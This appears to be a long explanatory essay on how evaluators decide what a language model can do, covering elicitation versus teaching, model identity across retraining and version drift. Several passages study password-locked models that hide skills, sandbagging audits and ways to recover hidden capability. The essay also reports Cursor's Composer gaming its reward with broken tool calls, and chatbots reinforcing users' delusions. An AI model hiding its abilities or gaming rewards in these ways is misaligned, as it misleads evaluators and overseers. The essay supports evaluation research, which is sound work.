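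Pickup (2016), in *Vetter on Varieties of Potentiality*, distinguishes the immediate manifestation of an iterated potentiality from its ultimate one. For a novice's ability to learn the violin, the immediate manifestation is the ability to play, and the ultimate manifestation is playing. A good performance after a year of lessons is therefore evidence that the novice could learn to play when the lessons began, but not that the novice could already play. Likewise, if a model passes a test after fine-tuning, that is evidence that it could learn the task beforehand, but not that it could already do it.

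### How unlimited training empties the word "can"

Suppose an evaluator decides to ignore this caution and count whatever training could produce. The trouble that follows can be set out in four steps:

1. A model can do a task if it could do the task after further training.
2. The further training may use any data, last any length of time and change any weight.
3. Training of that kind could turn one network into any other network of the same size and design, or near enough.
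4. So if any setting of the weights would do the task, every network of that size and design can do it, whatever its weights are now.

If being able to learn a task counts as being able to do it, then a capability claim describes a network's size and design, not what the network has learned so far. Two models with the same size and design would have the same capabilities, even if one writes software and the other produces gibberish.

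The third step is the least obvious, but developers' practice supports much of it. Pre-training normally starts from random weights, so a finished model's skills are ones that a random network acquired through training. Training adjusts weights in small steps and can get stuck, so no realistic run would reach some settings. But anyone who allows unlimited modification has little reason to forbid copying a finished model's weights into the random network. Networks would still differ in what they can do, because a small one may be unable to hold what a task requires. For large networks and tasks that some network of that size can do, the claim becomes nearly empty.

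An evaluator can avoid this conclusion by counting only what a system can do now, or by also counting what it could learn within a set limit on training.

### Counting only present ability

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a strict definition, under which a capability is present if the model's average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper divides capabilities that do not show at first into latent ones, which can be brought out by prompting or steering (intervening in the model's internal activity while it runs), and absent ones, which need explicit training. This is close to Aristotle's division, and it gives evaluators a simple way to tell the two apart, by checking whether the model had to be trained.

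The check gives a doubtful answer in the case that was hardest for Harding and Sharadin, a model trained so strongly against a task that no prompt gets it to try. If a very small amount of fine-tuning made the model do the task well, it probably already had most of the skill, yet the strict rule would class the skill as absent. Someone about to publish the weights still needs to know about the skill, because anyone could then do that fine-tuning.

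The rule can also be too generous, because a prompt can supply a skill as well as bring one out.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Researchers call it in-context learning when solved examples in the prompt improve a model's answers without changing its weights. Whether this is elicitation or teaching depends on what the prompt contributes.

When a prompt gives four English sentences with their French translations and asks for a translation of a fifth, the examples can only show a model that already knows French what the user wants, because four sentences are too few to teach the language. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task, including translation into French. An adaptation of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the pre-trained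 model Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. So little information could hardly hold a working French vocabulary, so the model must have had most of its French already.

A prompt could contain a dictionary and grammar of a language invented yesterday, followed by a sentence to translate. No model's training data included this language. If a model translates the sentence correctly, the vocabulary came from the prompt, and an evaluator can confirm this by swapping two dictionary entries and checking that the translation changes to match. Without the dictionary, the model fails. It seems wrong to say that the model could translate the language last week, before the language existed.

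Lewis's definition of a disposition requires the causal basis to be in the thing at the time of the claim. The weights already contained a basis for translating an unfamiliar language with the help of a dictionary and grammar, but none for translating this language without help. The model therefore had the assisted ability all along, and the prompt provided an occasion to exercise it. The ability to translate whatever sentence comes next looks unassisted, but it depends on the weights and the prompt together and lasts only while the dictionary stays in the prompt. The same event can thus be the exercise of an old ability, if "the model" means the weights, and the acquisition of a new one, if it means the whole running system. Frieder's game-playing agents, with their growing files, are a similar case.

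This creates a problem for any definition that counts whatever the weights do under some set of background conditions as a capability. The dictionary is part of those conditions, so the weights "can" translate the invented language, along with every other language whose description fits in a prompt and is one the model can follow. This is a smaller version of the collapse argument, with reading in place of training. Keeping the weights fixed does not prevent it, so the evaluator also has to specify what help the prompt may contain.

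Soft prompts make the boundary between learning a task and being able to do it even harder to draw. A model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers before processing it. An evaluator can insert extra lists that correspond to no words and train only those, leaving the model's weights unchanged. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) uses this technique to measure how far a model is from a behavior, defined as the smallest number of trained tokens that brings the model's error below a chosen threshold. Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning because methods that alter a model's internal workings may add capabilities that the original lacked.

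In one experiment, a model with 410 million weights had to repeat a single token indefinitely. Its error was 19.8 with no soft prompt, 0.158 with one trained token and 0.0003 with four, so very few trained tokens were enough to produce the behavior. For ordinary next-token prediction on data like the model's training text, the error was 2.64 with no soft prompt and 2.66 with 64 trained tokens. The model was already doing that task about as well as any of these prompts could make it.

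Nordby's worry about fine-tuning applies to soft prompts too, though less strongly. The inserted numbers come from training on examples of the task, and a long enough soft prompt could carry information that the weights lack, just as a dictionary does. The more useful part of the proposal is counting how much an evaluator must add to get a behavior, instead of asking whether the behavior is present.

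### How much training counts as modest?

The most influential attempt to allow some training but not too much comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. Beth Barnes repeated its definition that year in a call for research on evaluating alignment, which here means how far a model does what its user wants. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity to perform it, "possibly latent", and either of two conditions is enough to show this:

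- Someone can get the model to do the task by prompting, by altering its internals, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities without adding new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task that it could not do without doing this one.

The definition is generous because it has to help distinguish a lack of skill from a failure to do what the user wanted. Codex, for example, tended to write worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs. A critic who says this was not a lack of skill needs evidence that Codex could have written better code, and getting better code from it after a little fine-tuning would provide that evidence.

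"Much less data than pre-training used" is a loose limit, however. Pre-training can use terabytes of text, and a thousandth of one terabyte is a gigabyte, roughly a thousand long books. A person could learn several professions from that many books. The requirement that the technique draw on latent capabilities would exclude such a course of study. But evaluators can apply that requirement only if they can already tell elicitation from teaching, which the definition was supposed to help them do.

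One commenter on Barnes's post illustrates this difficulty with a model that gets better at single-digit sums after being fine-tuned on three-digit ones. If the training was minimal, the improvement shows what the model knew before, but the commenter admits to having no precise definition of "minimal". Another commenter objects to the second condition because someone who sees only a model's answers cannot know that it needs one task in order to do another. The model may reach the same answers by a different route. The reply concedes that evaluators must assume something about the model's internal workings, and adds that a model might use knowledge in its plans without being able to state it, as people do with subconscious knowledge. The objector answers that doing arithmetic internally is then a different task from outputting the result, so success at one does not show that the model can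 do the other.

Both conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. If modest fine-tuning fails, the definition does not imply that the model lacks the capability, although the failure is some evidence that the model lacks it.

A modification budget replaces the word "modest" with a stated amount of data, computing power or money. Vergara-Browne and colleagues give the idea an exact form by measuring the budget in bits. Let T be a task, δ the score required on it, and θ the model's weights. The difficulty of the task for someone who has the model is

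C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T.

The program must contain everything the evaluator adds, whether a prompt, a set of training examples or a small block of new weights. General-purpose software libraries do not count towards its length. If C(T_δ | θ) is at most b, the model is "(b, δ)-adaptable" to the task. An evaluator using this measure does not have to decide whether learning from the prompt counts as training, because the examples add to the program's length either way.

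The definition allows a program that ignores the model's weights and does the whole task by itself. Let C(T_δ) be the length of the shortest such program. If the budget is at least C(T_δ), every model passes, even one with random weights. The test is therefore informative about the model only if the budget is smaller than C(T_δ).

Below that point, whether a model counts as able to do a task depends on the bit budget chosen. On grade-school mathematics problems, the researchers could get a score of at most 1.1% from a randomly initialized Olmo3-7B. They got 67.6% from the pre-trained version, but needed about five million bits to do it. The version that had been through post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training) gained little from more than 10,000 bits. If the required score is 67%, only the post-trained model can do the mathematics with a budget of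 10,000 bits, while the pre-trained one can too with five million. Post-training had included practice problems for this test, which may explain part of the difference.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to pick a single budget and score, so they publish the whole curve. This suits research, but many readers of evaluation reports want a yes or no. For them, evaluators can base the budget on how the report will be used, for example on what a customer would pay to adapt a model or what a criminal group could afford. The budget need not mark a natural boundary, just as a bridge has a posted weight limit even though nothing special happens at exactly that weight.

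Bits are a poor unit for some of these purposes. They measure the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a 500-byte prompt counts as small even if it took a year to discover. *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2013) describes potential ability by how quickly a system is likely to attain the ability and how probable it is to do so, and stresses that the answer depends on the learner's environment. A budget in hours or money comes closer to measuring this. As with prompts, a claim that a model cannot reach a score within the budget depends on how thoroughly someone has searched, since no general method finds the shortest program.

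### Measuring what people achieve after instruction

Psychologists have long tested what people can learn as well as what they can already do. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* explains that most reasoning tests are static, meaning that the items come in a fixed order and the test taker gets no feedback. *Dynamic Testing in a Heterogeneous Clinical Sample* describes the result as "a snapshot of what an individual has already acquired". A dynamic test includes hints, feedback or lessons and measures what the person achieves with them. It draws on the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory of the "zone of proximal development", the range of tasks that a child cannot yet do alone but can do with help.

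*Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items* has a typical design. Gifted and average-ability children took two tests of reasoning by analogy, and all but the control group received training between them. The trainers used graduated prompts, a series of increasingly specific hints, so they could also record how much instruction each child needed. The researchers wrote harder items than earlier studies had used, because a child who gets nearly everything right at the start has little room to show learning. They predicted that the trained children would improve more than the control group, and that gifted children would start higher and gain more than average-ability children.

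The control group is needed because children often do better on a second attempt without any teaching. If trained children go from 8 correct answers to 14, while comparable untrained children go from 8 to 11, only three of the six extra answers are due to the training. A single score after training would not show this, nor would it distinguish a child who started at 13 from one who started at 5.

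Dynamic testing thus separates being able to do a task from being able to learn it. The first score estimates what a child can do now, and the gain, together with the number of hints, estimates how readily the child learns. Evaluators of models could likewise report two scores, one for the current weights and one after a stated amount of further training. Readers would then learn which skills a model could gain with little further training, and evaluators would not have to use "can" for both doing a task and learning to do it.

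The procedure is easier to control with models in one respect. Testing a child changes the child, whereas an evaluator can copy a checkpoint, train the copy and keep the original as the control. Because of Pickup's distinction, the trained copy's abilities are still only evidence about what the original could learn.

The two scores also matter to different people. A teacher cares about a child's capacity to learn because the child will go on learning. A company that buys access to a model it cannot fine-tune gets only what the current weights can do with the prompts and tools it supplies. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough data and computing power can train the model further, so the score after training is a better guide to what the model might soon do.

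## Is it still the same model after further training?

A model's name can refer to several things, and only some of them can gain or lose capabilities. It can refer to a particular set of weights. An evaluator who trains a copy of a checkpoint ends up with two sets of weights, and if they answer differently, they can't both be the model the evaluator started with. The name can also refer to something that lasts through changes, as a child does when learning French. Engineers and customers use it this way when they say that GPT-4 has got better or worse over a few months.

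### Four things a model's name can refer to

Harding and Sharadin define a model by its exact weights and architecture, and therefore by the function they compute. On this view, further training produces a second model and leaves the first unchanged. They argue that fine-tuning an existing model differs only in degree from training a new one that starts from the old weights.

If further training produces a new model, as Harding and Sharadin hold, then a model's capabilities are stable by definition. But they also say that a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech "retains" the underlying capability. Strictly, on their view, no model existed both before and after the training, so none could have retained it. The remark has to mean that the new model has a capability the old one also had, and only experiments can show whether that is true. Someone who has a test result for the old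 weights and wants to use the new ones still has to find out how much of the result applies to them.

A model's score can change even when its weights do not. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked a model questions that invited it to take more resources or independence than its task needed. The same unmodified model declined 2.8 percentage points less often on a later server than on an earlier one. Nearly all of the gap disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

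A name can also refer to a whole system, meaning the weights plus the software around them. A system changes whenever an engineer edits its hidden instructions, adds a tool or installs a filter. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output. The weights can still produce hate speech, but the filter masks that capability, so the system cannot.

Two systems built on one model can behave very differently. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. They tested ChatGPT-4o on the ChatGPT website and through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. It referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The researchers assumed that the weights were the same in both places, because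 OpenAI offers that API model for studying the website's behavior, but they could not check this.

Customers mostly use a model's name as a product label, and the provider can attach that label to different weights. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) distinguishes identifiers for a specific version from "rolling aliases", which the vendor updates in place. Even a name with a version number can be reassigned. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Other names were never meant to refer to one set of weights, such as "next edit suggestions", a feature of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant that has had several major model updates. Whether the model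 behind a label has kept its capabilities therefore has to be tested.

Finally, a name can refer to a line of successive versions, which gains and loses capabilities as Jian does over a lifetime. *The Moving Target* tested three generations of each of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) using five tests of trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is mostly a matter of propensity. Scores changed between neighboring generations by much more than chance would explain.

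A line of models can also branch. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on the same checkpoint, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. This suggests that 2.5 was trained separately from that checkpoint rather than from Composer 2, despite the version numbers. If each were the same model as Kimi K2.5, they would also be the same model as each other, yet Cursor describes 2.5 as substantially more intelligent. Sharing a starting checkpoint is therefore not enough to make two versions the same model, and anyone making a claim about the capabilities of a line has to specify the version.

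### The fixed point rule

Harding and Sharadin think that what counts as the model is largely a matter of convention, which evaluators should settle by asking what is useful. They propose the "fixed point" perspective, in which a feature of the setup counts as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it constant across all evaluations of the model. Evaluators often vary prompts and sampling methods, so these are background conditions. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is also a background condition because researchers have raised scores on a set of visual puzzles by changing it, even though developers train each model with a particular tokenizer. The weights stay the same from test to test, so they are part of the model.

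Under this rule, the answer depends on the evaluator's access. OpenAI can vary ChatGPT's hidden instructions, so it can treat them as background conditions. An outside auditor who can only use the website cannot, so for the auditor the instructions are part of the model. This is reasonable as long as each states which evaluations they mean.

The rule causes a problem when applied over time. Suppose an evaluator tests a product every month and the company retrains the weights between tests. Because the weights vary across the evaluations, the rule treats them as a background condition, and only the architecture and the name stay constant. But Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability requires success under only one suitable set of conditions, so the product would have every capability that any weights could give its architecture. Allowing unlimited training leads to the same problem.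 An evaluator can avoid this by applying the rule only to tests run on the same weights, but then the rule no longer helps to decide whether weights belong to the model.

Fine-tuning by a customer causes a different problem. One common method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Where the original network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, the adapted network multiplies it by

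W + BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. Kaplan used this method and loaded a base model and several additions side by side on one server. In that arrangement the base weights stay constant while the additions vary, so the fixed point rule treats an addition as a background condition, like a prompt. The customer still has the developer's model. But an engineer could instead add BA to W once and save the sum as an ordinary set of weights. By the same rule, the customer would then have a new model, although its answers would be the same apart from rounding.

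The number of models should not depend on how someone stores the files. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with the function it computes, which handles the case better. Both arrangements compute the same function, and that function differs from the one the developer tested, so the customer has a new model either way.

Further training may change a model without a customer noticing. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When three-quarters of the advice was harmful and reasoning was off, the model declined extra resources or independence 30 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning on, the gap was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Reasoning appears to have masked a change in the model's propensity, so a company that tested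 only with reasoning on could have concluded that the harmful advice had no effect. Kaplan tested only one other model, which does not reason before answering, and leaves open whether reasoning also hides such changes in larger models.

### Products that keep learning in use

Cursor retrains some of its models from the behavior of the people using them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described the method in September 2025 for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

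0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Training therefore pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance that the user will accept it is above one in four. The method needs data from the version in training, so Cursor has to release new checkpoints often. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next step took one and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. A model could achieve this by withholding its weakest suggestions, without getting better at predicting edits. The figures therefore show a change in propensity, but not how much capability changed.

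*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) extends the approach to Composer, which writes and edits code as an agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

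Composer learned some unwanted behaviors during further training. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it did not write. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. An outside tester who counted completed edits during that time could have mistaken fewer attempts for a loss of skill.

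If the exact weights define the model, Cursor can release several models in a day, and a test that runs overnight may cover more than one of them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on a checkpoint that Cursor no longer serves, so a claim about what Composer can do is useful to them only if it covers successive versions. Their main reason to believe such a claim is that Cursor tests each version before release. That testing could miss a slow decline. If Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the one before, a loss of 0.2 percentage points might pass every time and add up to six points after 30 releases.

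A system with a memory, like Frieder's game-playing agents, can also learn without new weights. If the memory counts as part of the system, each user gradually ends up with a different system. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next. Under the fixed point rule, this made the absence of stored memories part of the model they tested. They suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions, but their tests could not show this. An evaluator could treat memory the way dynamic testing treats lessons, and test the system once with an empty memory and again after a stated amount of use.

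### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of change under one name concerns two models that are now long out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions of each at the time, so the researchers could compare them directly. These are some of their results for GPT-4:

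| What the researchers counted | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly labeled prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Correct counts of "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Programs that passed tests exactly as written | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Correct answers on a medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
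| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21% | 5% |

The last two rows concern propensity. For example, the June version often declined to give an opinion, saying it had none. The other rows appear to concern capability, and readers could easily conclude from them that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics and programming.

The June version was probably better at programming than the March version, even though its score fell from 52% to 10%. It put formatting marks around its code, which a website would use to display the code neatly, and the automatic judge rejected the marks as invalid code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved more problems than the March one. Harding and Sharadin cite this result as an example of a success condition that depends too much on formatting. The drop in score still mattered to anyone whose software ran the model's output directly,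 and the June version had failed to follow the prompt's instruction to give only code.

Formatting can inflate a gain too. On questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one March example, GPT-4 found the right answer, but the surrounding software could not read it because it was in the wrong format.

The mathematics results depend on whether the model wrote out its reasoning. The prompts asked for step-by-step work, but on the prime number task the June version wrote only about four characters on average, usually just a verdict, while the March version wrote 638. The June version called almost every number composite, which was right half the time because half the numbers were prime. When Chen and colleagues dropped the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from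 33 points to under nine. On happy numbers (those that eventually reach 1 when repeatedly replaced by the sum of their digits' squares), the June version did slightly better than the March version without the request, scoring 32.0% against 27.0%.

Most of the fall in mathematics therefore happened because the June version no longer wrote out steps when this prompt asked for them. It may have kept the capability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, if some other prompt would have made it work through the problem. The experiment did not include a search for such a prompt. The medical exam is a better candidate for a real loss of capability, but the drop there was only about four points.

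*ChatLog* tracked ChatGPT's scores month by month in 2023. On a reading comprehension test, its score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. That score measures word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, so a wordier style could lower it without any loss of understanding. Across the tests, scores changed mainly between March and April and between June and July, which suggests occasional updates more than gradual drift.

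### Later changes under one name

More recent evidence mostly concerns propensity. Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an API model name that OpenAI says points to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses. They compared their own conversations from early October 2025 with mid-August results from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench, for the same 14 opening prompts. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help. In October it showed more helpful behavior than harmful, by a similar margin.

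An AI grader scored the conversations in both months. In October, human graders also found more helpful than harmful behavior, but by a factor of about two and a half. The sample is small, and differences between the two testing procedures might explain some of the reversal. However, ChatGPT-4o scored about the same on both tests, so it is more likely that OpenAI changed what it was serving as GPT-5.

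Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such changes make safety testing "practically for naught". Of the two model names they tested twice, one stayed stable, and OpenAI openly described the other as pointing to a model that changes. Their result is a good reason not to assume that a finding about propensity will hold from one month to the next under a name whose underlying model changes, but it doesn't show whether GPT-5 gained or lost any capability.

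Some studies test whether propensities persist across separately released versions of a model. Kaplan reports that Naser (2026), in *Tracing Moral Value Drift Across Large Language Model Generations and Their Societal Implications*, found changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* (Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, 2026) covered six platforms and found mostly stable moral profiles, with a few exceptions. Both studies concern what models favor, so neither can show whether a skill lasts from one version to the next.

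The model behind a name may also change and then change back. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports on 29 days of questioning chatbots, including Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Each day the researchers also asked Sonnet 5 when its knowledge ended. It usually said January 2026, but on 18–21 September and again on 23 and 24 September it said the end of August. On those six days its comments were about 16% longer, and it rated proposed reforms as less contested and smaller in effect, while its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A model's statements about its own training are unreliable evidence, but here they changed together with its style and judgments, so Anthropic was probably serving a different model or configuration on those days. Someone who tested Sonnet 5 only on 17 and 25 September could have got matching results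 and concluded that nothing had changed in between.

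## When training brings out a skill, was the skill already there?

Evaluators who suspect that a model can do more than it shows often fine-tune a copy of it on examples of the task and then test the copy. If the copy does well, the training may have brought out a skill the original already had, or it may have taught the copy a new one. Testing a wire connected to an electro-fink, an imagined machine that makes a dead wire live on contact, similarly leaves open whether the wire was live before the test. Anyone who can see the machine can allow for its effect, but nobody can yet read most of a model's skills off its weights, so evaluators need other ways to work out what their training supplied.

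### A skill with one part missing

Suppose a model knows its times tables and can add long numbers, but in long multiplication it never shifts the second row of working one place to the left. For 34 × 12 it adds 68 and 34 and answers 102, when it should add 68 and 340 and answer 408. Ten worked examples teach it to shift the row, and the trained copy multiplies correctly. Ten examples are far too few to teach arithmetic from nothing, but they only had to teach the missing step, so their small number doesn't show that the original could already do long multiplication.

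Lewis's analysis of dispositions implies that the original could not do long multiplication. In his example of a finkish partial lack, a glass has the brittle structure it needs to break but gets the necessary tension only from the blow. Similarly, the original had the arithmetic that helps to cause the copy's correct answers, but it lacked the shifting step, which also helps to cause them. A causal basis must include every internal property that contributes to the response, so the original had no complete basis for long multiplication. It did have a basis for a second-order disposition, the disposition to learn long multiplication from ten examples.

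Now suppose a second model can do every step, but has a trained habit of answering "I don't know" to any multiplication. The same ten examples break the habit. This model had the whole basis from the start, and the habit masked it. Lewis evidently doesn't require a basis to include the absence of obstacles, so the model wasn't missing a part just because the copy's answers also depend on the habit being gone. He allows that a brittle glass with a built-in hardening mechanism is disposed to break, even though the mechanism would have to fail before the glass broke.

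Both models score badly before training and well after it. Under Lewis's analysis, only the second could already multiply before training, but an evaluator who sees just the scores can't tell which model is which.

### Models with a known hidden skill

Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose hidden skills they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, fine-tuned models that were good at a task on examples that gave a good answer when a password surrounded the question and a much weaker model's answer otherwise. In the programming experiment, a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights learned to write code as poor as that of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size, unless the password was there.

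The password contains no information about programming, so if the locked model programs well when given the password, the skill must already be in the weights. This fits Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, under which a model has a capability if some prompt brings it out without supplying it. A prompt containing a dictionary, for example, would supply the ability to translate.

They then tried to recover the hidden skills by further fine-tuning without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information and is easier to memorize.

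The training also unlocked skills that the demonstrations did not cover. When the researchers locked one model on both programming and mathematics and then trained it on demonstrations from only one, its performance recovered on the other as well. Fine-tuning could even unlock skills that had different passwords. This transfer is the strongest evidence in the study that the training brought out existing skills, because solved mathematics problems cannot teach a model to program. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was much less effective.

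Fine-tuning was less reliable without good demonstrations. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed Llama 7B but did worse than they did with the password, no matter how many answers they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to check answers. In one version, the model answered 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the skill in programming and in criticizing faulty code. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the training found few correct answers to reward. An evaluator could therefore miss a skill completely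 if there are no good demonstrations and the model doesn't succeed even occasionally.

Because fine-tuning had created these locks, it might remove them more easily than it could remove whatever hides a skill in an ordinary model. To check, the researchers trained small models from random weights on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations, though the number was still small.

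All these experiments started with models that already had a hidden skill, and found that a few good demonstrations usually bring it out. They don't show that any skill that appears after a few demonstrations was already there. To test that, researchers also need to give the same training to models without the hidden skill.

### Testing models that hide nothing

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which means hiding one's true ability in a test. One team of researchers prepared a mixture of password-locked models and harmless decoys, and another team tried to tell them apart. Training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance in every locked model. But it sometimes raised the decoys' scores too, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been locked. Nor does the rise alone establish whether the decoys learned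 something from the demonstration or only saw what kind of answer the test required.

An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a skill is absent because training failed to bring it out. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning recovered little of the hidden skill in two password-locked models, and that results varied widely between runs. They recovered much more when they trained adjustments to a few selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The skill was in the weights throughout, so the amount an evaluator could recover depended on the method as well as the model.

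*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test with a comparison built in. An evaluator fine-tunes a model on some behavior while changing only a random fraction p of its trainable weights, then repeats the training with all of them free to change, and calculates

R = (score after training a fraction p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

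The evaluator also calculates R, the score after restricted training divided by the score after unrestricted training, for control models of similar size that supposedly lack the behavior. Suppose the suspect model scores 60% when only one weight in a thousand can change and 80% when all can, giving an R of 0.75, while the controls have an R of about 0.1. The suspect model then probably had much of what the behavior requires. Dividing by the unrestricted score accounts for behaviors that models never fully learn. The method's weak point is the choice of controls. Researchers need other evidence that the controls lack the behavior, and a control that merely learns slowly could also have a low R.

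### Measuring how much information the training supplied

Scores from before and after training don't show what happened during it. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that also uses the course of training. Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much information a model absorbs from its training examples that also helps with new examples.

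The measure is built from losses. If a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of p, its loss on that question is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, a probability of one eighth gives three bits, and certainty gives zero. The evaluator records the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. Once training is over, the evaluator measures the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. Then

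EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L),

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the n training examples and L is the finished model's average loss on new ones.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with a story about Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers to which the current model gives a high probability. After each answer, they both train their models in the same way. The total number of bits she sends is the sum of the losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Encoding each new answer would take L bits even with the finished model, so the formula subtracts L for every example. The remainder is the information that training put into the model.

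In two invented runs of ten examples, the loss starts at 3.0 bits and the finished model has a loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, so the probability of the correct answer rises from 12.5% to about 87%.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses before each update | 3.0, 0.6, then eight of 0.2 | 3.0, 2.7, 2.4 and so on down to 0.3 |
| Sum of the losses | 5.2 | 16.5 |
| Ten times the final loss | 2.0 | 2.0 |
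| EDL | 3.2 bits | 14.5 bits |

In run A, all of the improvement comes from the first two examples, as one would expect if training only had to select a skill the model already had. In run B, the loss falls a little with every example, as if the model were learning the task piece by piece. The two runs would look the same if we compared only the scores before and after training.

A single example can greatly improve a model that only has to choose among things it can already do. Suppose a model considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them gives the answer "yes" to a certain question. The model then gives "yes" a probability of one eighth. If "yes" is correct, the loss on that example is three bits, but afterward the model can follow the right rule and make no mistakes. By contrast, when a model trains on random answers, excess description length (EDL) stays near zero however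 long training lasts, because nothing the model memorizes helps with new questions.

Donoway and colleagues distinguish elicitation from teaching by looking at how EDL changes with the amount of data. An evaluator trains separate fresh copies of the model on, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples, then divides each copy's EDL by its number of examples. This average falls from the start in elicitation, because later examples add little to what the model gained from the first few, but it can rise before it falls in teaching.

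The rise may seem odd, because a model that lacks a skill has its highest losses at the beginning. Donoway and colleagues explain it with a simplified task made up of K separate facts that are equally likely to come up, where the loss on an unknown fact is Δ bits higher than on a known one. On average,

EDL/n ≈ (KΔ/n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

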